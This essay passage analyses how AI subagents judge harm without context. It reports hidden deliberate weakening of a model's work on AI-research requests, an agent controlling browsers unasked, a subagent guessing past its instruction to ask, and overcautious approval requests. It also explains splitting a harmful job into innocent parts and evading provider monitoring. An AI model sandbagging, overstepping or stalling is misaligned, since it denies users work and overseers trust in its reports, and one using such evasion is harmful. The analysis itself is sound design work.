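The threshold rule doesn't require a subagent to consider each part separately. Suppose a project would do harm of 1,000 and needs 20 parts, none of which the attacker can get elsewhere. Refusing any one part would prevent all the harm, so *H* is 1,000 for each part, not 50. But many honest people may want the same part, which makes *p* very small, and the subagent can't tell the attacker's request from theirs. Under the rule, the subagent may well comply, which would be correct for that request considered alone.

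Sorting tasks by uplift, or how much they add to what is already available, helps somewhat. In most divided projects, many of the parts are available in textbooks or free software, so refusing them would prevent little. An attacker also needs the few parts that are hard to get elsewhere, and those belong in a higher tier even on their own. Sorting by uplift fails when the difficulty lies in choosing and combining ordinary parts, because the orchestrator then does the dangerous work and no subagent sees it.

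A better reply is that someone other than the subagent has to monitor the calls as a group. The harness can do this for one job, and the model's developer can do it for an account over a longer time. Anthropic retains prompts and outputs from Fable 5 for 30 days, and Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists "multirequest abuse" among the things Anthropic hopes to catch. This is evidence that Anthropic takes the problem seriously, but not that the monitoring works. Longer histories usually helped in the detection studies described earlier, but false alarms remain a problem.

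Monitoring also has gaps that a developer can't close alone. An attacker can send half the parts to one company's models and half to another's, or use a model that runs on their own computers, and nobody would see the whole project. For businesses that can't let a developer keep their data, Anthropic is introducing a system that runs automated monitoring on records stored in the customer's own cloud. By default, only the customer's staff review what it flags. This protects confidential work, but it would help less if the customer were the attacker.

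The harness could also rate the whole job before the orchestrator divides it and attach that rating to every part. A subagent given an ordinary chemistry question would then know that the question was part of a high-risk job, without learning who wanted the work or why. This works only if the person states the real purpose at the start.

### When a task lands in the wrong tier

A subagent can also misjudge how much harm a task could do when nobody has split the task into parts. A folder marked "old" sometimes holds the only copy of a contract, and a routine question about a medicine can look like one about a poison.

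Choosing the higher tier whenever there is doubt lowers the average loss only in some harnesses. The table shows the average loss from each mistake when the subagent can only comply or refuse, with the benefit of a legitimate task set to 1.

| Probability of harm | Mistake | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | Treats an *H* of 100 as 10, and complies | 3.8 |
| 4.8% | Treats an *H* of 10 as 100, and refuses | 0.48 |
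| 0.11% | Treats an *H* of 1,000 as 100, and complies | 0.11 |
| 0.11% | Treats an *H* of 100 as 1,000, and refuses | 0.89 |

When subagents routinely receive context, its absence is a warning sign, and underrating a task's potential harm causes eight times as much loss as overrating it. When context is rare, the ratio is reversed. A developer who cautiously rounds up the harm of every doubtful task in a harness that rarely passes on context could therefore do more damage than good. The exception is a possible catastrophe, because even at a probability of 0.11%, treating an *H* of 1,000,000 as 100 would cause an average loss of about 1,110.

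Some tiers are easier to assign than others. The harness can detect that Call C needs the delete command and check whether the storage folder keeps earlier versions. It can then place the call correctly without relying on the orchestrator, which might describe the job as "tidying up". The danger in Call D is in the content of the answer, so the developer needs a classifier that reads the content, and has to accept that it will make some errors.

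A classifier's error rate can also depend on the kind of work. Fable 5's original biology filter would rarely have interrupted an accountant, but it could interrupt a doctor who wanted help interpreting test results. The rate in one profession can therefore be much higher than an average such as "fewer than 5% of sessions". A company should measure the rate on its own tasks before relying on the classifier.

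### Who sets the tiers

People who agree on the arithmetic can still disagree about *H*, and therefore about who should estimate it. Anthropic faced this dispute in June 2026, after saying in a technical document that Fable would identify requests to help develop advanced language models and limit its own effectiveness on them without telling the user. Willison (2026) describes a "huge outcry" in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, and reports that the company apologised and made the switch to a weaker model visible.

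Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower and so produce very few false positives. That is an advantage, but hidden limits would be especially damaging for subagents. An orchestrator that receives deliberately weakened work sees no refusal, so it has none to report and no reason to send the task elsewhere, and the person who asked for the work may build on it.

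Making the limit visible didn't settle whether it should exist. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category entirely. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic is entitled to filter cybersecurity and biology, and calls that consistent, but describes the restriction on AI development as the damaging part. Anthropic said it was concerned that faster AI development is risky, though it was uncertain how severe the risk was. It also has a commercial interest in the restriction, since some of the people affected are building competing models. Its uncertainty and commercial interest don't show that its estimate of the risk is wrong, but together they are a good reason for someone else to check it.

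Governments already have some influence over the tiers. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, and it launched Mythos 5.1 only to some US organisations. A hospital laboratory in another country could therefore get less help than a US laboratory with the same question, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the answer is.

The company that runs the agents knows which folders hold the only copy of something and which servers it owns, so it can set the limits for Calls B and C more accurately than any model developer. It has a weaker claim to relax the limits on Call D, because the company bears most of the loss if its own files disappear, but most victims of an escaped pathogen would be people who had no say in the company's settings.

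## Asking for the missing purpose

A subagent that lacks context can also ask for it. Asking pauses the task without refusing it and, unlike any of the defaults, might get the subagent the context it lacks.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), a standard that lets one agent delegate work to another, treats a pause for input differently from a refusal. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) lists nine task states. Four are final, including "rejected", and sending a message to a task in a final state returns an error. "Input required" is an interrupted state, so the orchestrator can reply and the same task continues. After a refusal, the orchestrator has to start a new task.

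### How the exchange works

Suppose Call C, the deletion of old files, concerns a folder where deletion is permanent. The exchange could have four steps:

1. **The subagent does the safe part first.** It lists the files and checks when anyone last opened them, which may answer the question.
2. **It asks for the missing fact and gives the reason.** For example: "Who approved deleting these 340 files, and where is the approval recorded? I can't restore them afterwards. Without an answer I'll move them to a holding folder."
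3. **The orchestrator answers, passes the question to a person, or admits that it doesn't know.**
4. **The subagent checks the answer and then resumes, narrows the task or stops.** If the approval covers only exports from 2023, it deletes those and leaves the rest.

The orchestrator must be free to say "I don't know", or an honest one that never received a reason will probably guess.

A dishonest sender can also learn from a question what the subagent wants to hear. If the subagent asks "Did the server's owner agree to this?", the sender can just say yes. Lying is harder if the subagent asks "Where can I find the owner's agreement?", because it can then go and look.

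### What the protocols support

A2A supports the pause, but Google Cloud's technical reference for the protocol, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, lists no message field for a task's purpose or for the person who made the original request. A message must have an identifier, a role and some content, and it can also carry free-form metadata. As with OpenAI's models, the role "user" doesn't show that a person wrote the message. An agent can declare an extension to the protocol and require callers to comply with it. A developer could use one to make a purpose field compulsory, so the subagent would have less to ask about.

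The Model Context Protocol, the standard for connecting agents to tools, has a feature called elicitation. It lets a server, the program that offers tools, ask questions of the client, the software that calls them. If a harness offers a subagent to the orchestrator as a tool, the subagent is on the server's side and can ask questions the same way.

Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) requires every question to include a message explaining why the server needs the interaction. One of its examples reads only "Please provide your GitHub username", so a question can include a message without telling the person why the server is asking. The client must also show which server is asking and let the person decline.

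A person asked for the purpose can accept, decline or cancel the request. Declining is an explicit no, but a request can be cancelled for other reasons, such as the person closing the window without choosing or the browser failing to load. A subagent can therefore infer more from a refusal to state a purpose than from a cancelled request, which the person may not have seen.

The forms can include default answers, and clients that support defaults should fill them in beforehand. Defaults are convenient for fields such as country or file format. But if the question is "Has the owner approved this deletion?", a default of "yes" would let someone record an approval with one careless click, so the developer should leave that field empty.

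Until July 2026, a server needed an open connection to the client to ask for input. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) describes the replacement, in which the server replies that it needs input and ends the original request. The client gathers the answers and resends the request with them attached. The server can store what it needs between the two requests in a string that the client returns unchanged. The server should tie this string to one user and one request and give it a short expiry, which makes it harder to reuse approval for one folder on a different one. These checks protect the string, but the client could still have made up the answer.

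The change makes it practical for more tools to ask questions. Supabase, a database company, says in the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) that it couldn't easily support elicitation before. It now expects its tools to confirm the cost of a new project, or a query that would delete data, before acting.

Every result must now also be labeled "complete" or "input_required", according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026). This addresses the problem in ZeroClaw, where a subagent's question would come back marked as a success. Clients must treat results from older servers, which have no label, as complete, so a question that one of these servers writes as ordinary text can still look like finished work.

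### Whether a question reaches a person

These features help only if the harness uses them. In *The Completion Bias*, a May 2026 report on Cursor's forum, Nikolay_Kolev describes a subagent that was told to ask a human which branch (version of the code) to start from if the prompt didn't name one. The subagent picked a branch itself and finished the job. The user was introducing agents across a department and couldn't guarantee the quality of their work if they wouldn't pause.

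A reply on the forum offered two explanations. The orchestrator may have done the work itself, in which case the subagent's instructions never loaded. Even when a Cursor subagent does run, it returns a single result and cannot reach the user before then, so it "completes by guessing". The reply suggested that the orchestrator confirm the base branch first, and that the subagent return at once with "NEEDS_INPUT: base branch not provided" if the branch was still missing.

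That workaround would suit many harnesses because it needs no special protocol, but the subagent's run ends when it asks the question. If the orchestrator has to start a new subagent with the answer, that subagent must read everything again, whereas an A2A task can continue where it stopped.

The user solved the problem differently, by making the subagent ask its question first, before it could look at the code. From then on it asked every time. The user had also told the orchestrator not to bypass the subagent, so either change could have helped. The order of steps is a plausible cause because a subagent that has already seen a list of branches can guess from it. The same would apply to Call C, where a subagent that finds files from 2019 in the folder can easily assume that nobody needs them. It may be better to write the question before the search and drop it if the search answers it.

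Other software does let an agent ask a person. *Advanced*, a page in the manual for the agent framework AG2, describes how a remote agent's question goes to a function that the developer writes. In the example, the function waits for somebody to type a reply, and then the agent continues. The question doesn't appear in the final response, so a developer who wants to know how often subagents ask has to log the questions separately.

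The function can respond without involving anyone. In an example from the Model Context Protocol's Python documentation, the code itself returns "accept" along with an answer. This is sensible for a setting such as a region, which the developer can fix in advance. But it means "accept" doesn't prove a person agreed, even though the specification defines it as the user's explicit approval. For a permanent deletion, the subagent would need a record of who answered.

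Agent Client Protocol (2026), a standard that connects coding agents to the programs people use them in, made elicitation a stable feature on July 24. The protocol requires the client to identify the agent that is asking. This is useful when a question has passed through several layers, since a person may trust the orchestrator they have been talking to more than a subagent they have never heard of.

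### What an unverified answer is worth

In Call B, the check for a known security flaw, the subagent can compare version numbers straight away and ask about permission only if the job requires attacking the server. An honest orchestrator that knows who owns the server can reply at once with the location of the signed agreement. An attacker can reply that the company owns it, and an honest orchestrator that was never told who does may give the same reply, because most of the servers it hears about do belong to the company.

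We can use the earlier figures for a harness where context is routine to estimate how informative such a reply is. Of the 1,049 calls that arrived without context, 50 were harmful. Suppose the subagent asks for a purpose every time, and that honest senders give a plausible one in 90% of cases and otherwise admit they don't know, while attackers give a plausible one in 60%.

| Reply | Harmful calls | Benign calls | Probability of harm |
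|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking | 50 | 999 | 4.8% |
| A plausible purpose | 30 | 899 | 3.2% |
| No purpose | 20 | 100 | 17% |

A plausible purpose barely lowers the estimated chance that the sender is an attacker. With a benefit of 1, it would turn a refusal into compliance only if the possible harm were between about 20 and 30. Failing to give a purpose raises the estimate more, and would turn compliance into a refusal if the harm were between 5 and 20. Five out of six senders who give no purpose are still honest. If attackers invented reasons as often as honest senders supplied them, the subagent would learn nothing from either reply.

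A record of approval is much stronger evidence. Suppose the subagent asks where the approval is recorded and finds it for 800 of the benign calls and for one harmful call, whose sender forged it. The probability of harm for those calls falls to about 0.12%, low enough to proceed when the possible harm is 100 times the benefit. The other 199 honest senders would still have to wait or accept limited help.

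An unverified answer is useful for more than judging whether the sender is honest. In Call C, where the main danger is an accident, the sender usually has no reason to lie. If the orchestrator replies that it wants to free up space because a backup exists, the subagent can look for the backup. If there isn't one, asking has prevented a loss, even though the orchestrator answered honestly.

The orchestrator's answer can also limit the task. If the orchestrator says it is checking the company's web shop, the subagent has a reason to leave the payroll server alone, even if that is false. A subagent can safely narrow its work based on an unverified answer, but it should be much more hesitant to expand it.

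### Too few questions and too many

Agents make both mistakes. In *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, Willison (2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to look through a program's dependencies for the cause of an unwanted scrollbar. Willison returned to the computer to find the agent opening browser windows in Firefox and then Safari, though nobody had told it to control a browser. This was a main agent with a clear purpose, and the result was harmless, but it shows how far an agent may go to finish a job when it could have stopped and asked.

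*How to stop Claude Code from asking for confirmation mid-task* describes the opposite problem, a five-step job in which Claude asked for permission after every step. It suggests telling Claude to raise anything unclear before starting and not to ask between steps. Kolev's fix for a subagent that never asked also put the question at the beginning.

Anthropic's developer guides note that Fable 5 can, in rare cases late in a long session, ask for permission when it already has enough to proceed. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has a section called "Keep caution from piling up" on agents that "ask for approvals they don't need, or hold back routine work". The guide also reports that Fable 5.2 sometimes ends a long task early with an offer to continue, more often at low and medium effort, where the model thinks less. It recommends low effort for high-volume work such as fast subagents,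 so a developer who follows that advice may see more unnecessary stops from subagents than from the orchestrator. The developer should check that a question concerns a missing fact before passing it to a person.

These reports show that both failures happen, but they can't show how often. A company could measure its own rates by taking 200 real tasks, removing a necessary fact from half of them, and counting the questions in each half. It needs both counts because a subagent that always asks would score perfectly on the tasks with a missing fact but ask needless questions on the rest.

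Too many questions also make the answers worse. In the earlier example of a harness where context is rare, 90,010 calls arrived without it, and 100 of those were harmful. A person who had to approve each one would see about 900 requests for every harmful one, and would probably start clicking "yes" without reading long before a harmful request arrived. With this approval fatigue, an approval no longer shows that anyone reviewed the request. The remedy is to ask only when the answer could change what the subagent does. Call A, the date reformatting, needs no question about purpose, and neither does Call C if the subagent can use a holding folder.

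### Unattended runs, time limits and loops

Many agents work unattended. For these runs, Anthropic suggests telling Fable 5 that the user cannot answer questions mid-task and that asking will "block the work". Anthropic also recommends a tool that lets an agent show the user a message without stopping. The tool returns only an acknowledgement, so the agent can use it to report a problem but not to get an answer.

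Even if each of the 20 subagents on a job has only a 5% chance of needing to ask a question, independent of the others, about 64% of such jobs will include at least one. If the subagents ask at the start, a person can answer all the questions in one sitting before leaving. If they work in sequence and ask as they go, the job could stop on Monday night, resume on Tuesday morning and stop again an hour later.

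In A2A, as Ghumare explains, the orchestrator's call waits by default until the task finishes or is interrupted, so a question from the subagent returns control immediately and the orchestrator can do other work. The developer still has to decide how long the question stays open. In the Model Context Protocol, the short expiry that protects against reuse could also cause the server to reject an answer given the next morning, and the subagent would have to ask again.

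If no answer arrives in time, the subagent should do what it said it would do without one. For Call C, that means moving the files, and for Call B, comparing version numbers. The subagent shouldn't treat silence as consent. Silence is also a weak warning sign, because at 3 a.m. everyone was most likely asleep.

Loops are a risk when software answers the questions. Model Context Protocol allows a server to repeat a question until it has what it needs, and the Python client keeps retrying until it gets a final result. If the subagent keeps asking for a purpose and the client's code keeps giving the same inadequate answer, the exchange could continue, costing money, until somebody notices. One follow-up question is usually enough. After that, the subagent should narrow the task or stop, and report which fact was missing.

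A subagent's question can also go unanswered because the harness handles it as an error. *A2A Streaming and Async Tasks for Long-Running Agent Workflows* reports that many teams treat "input required" as an error code. If the harness responds to errors by trying another subagent, it may keep going until one of them guesses, and the person who could have answered never sees the question.
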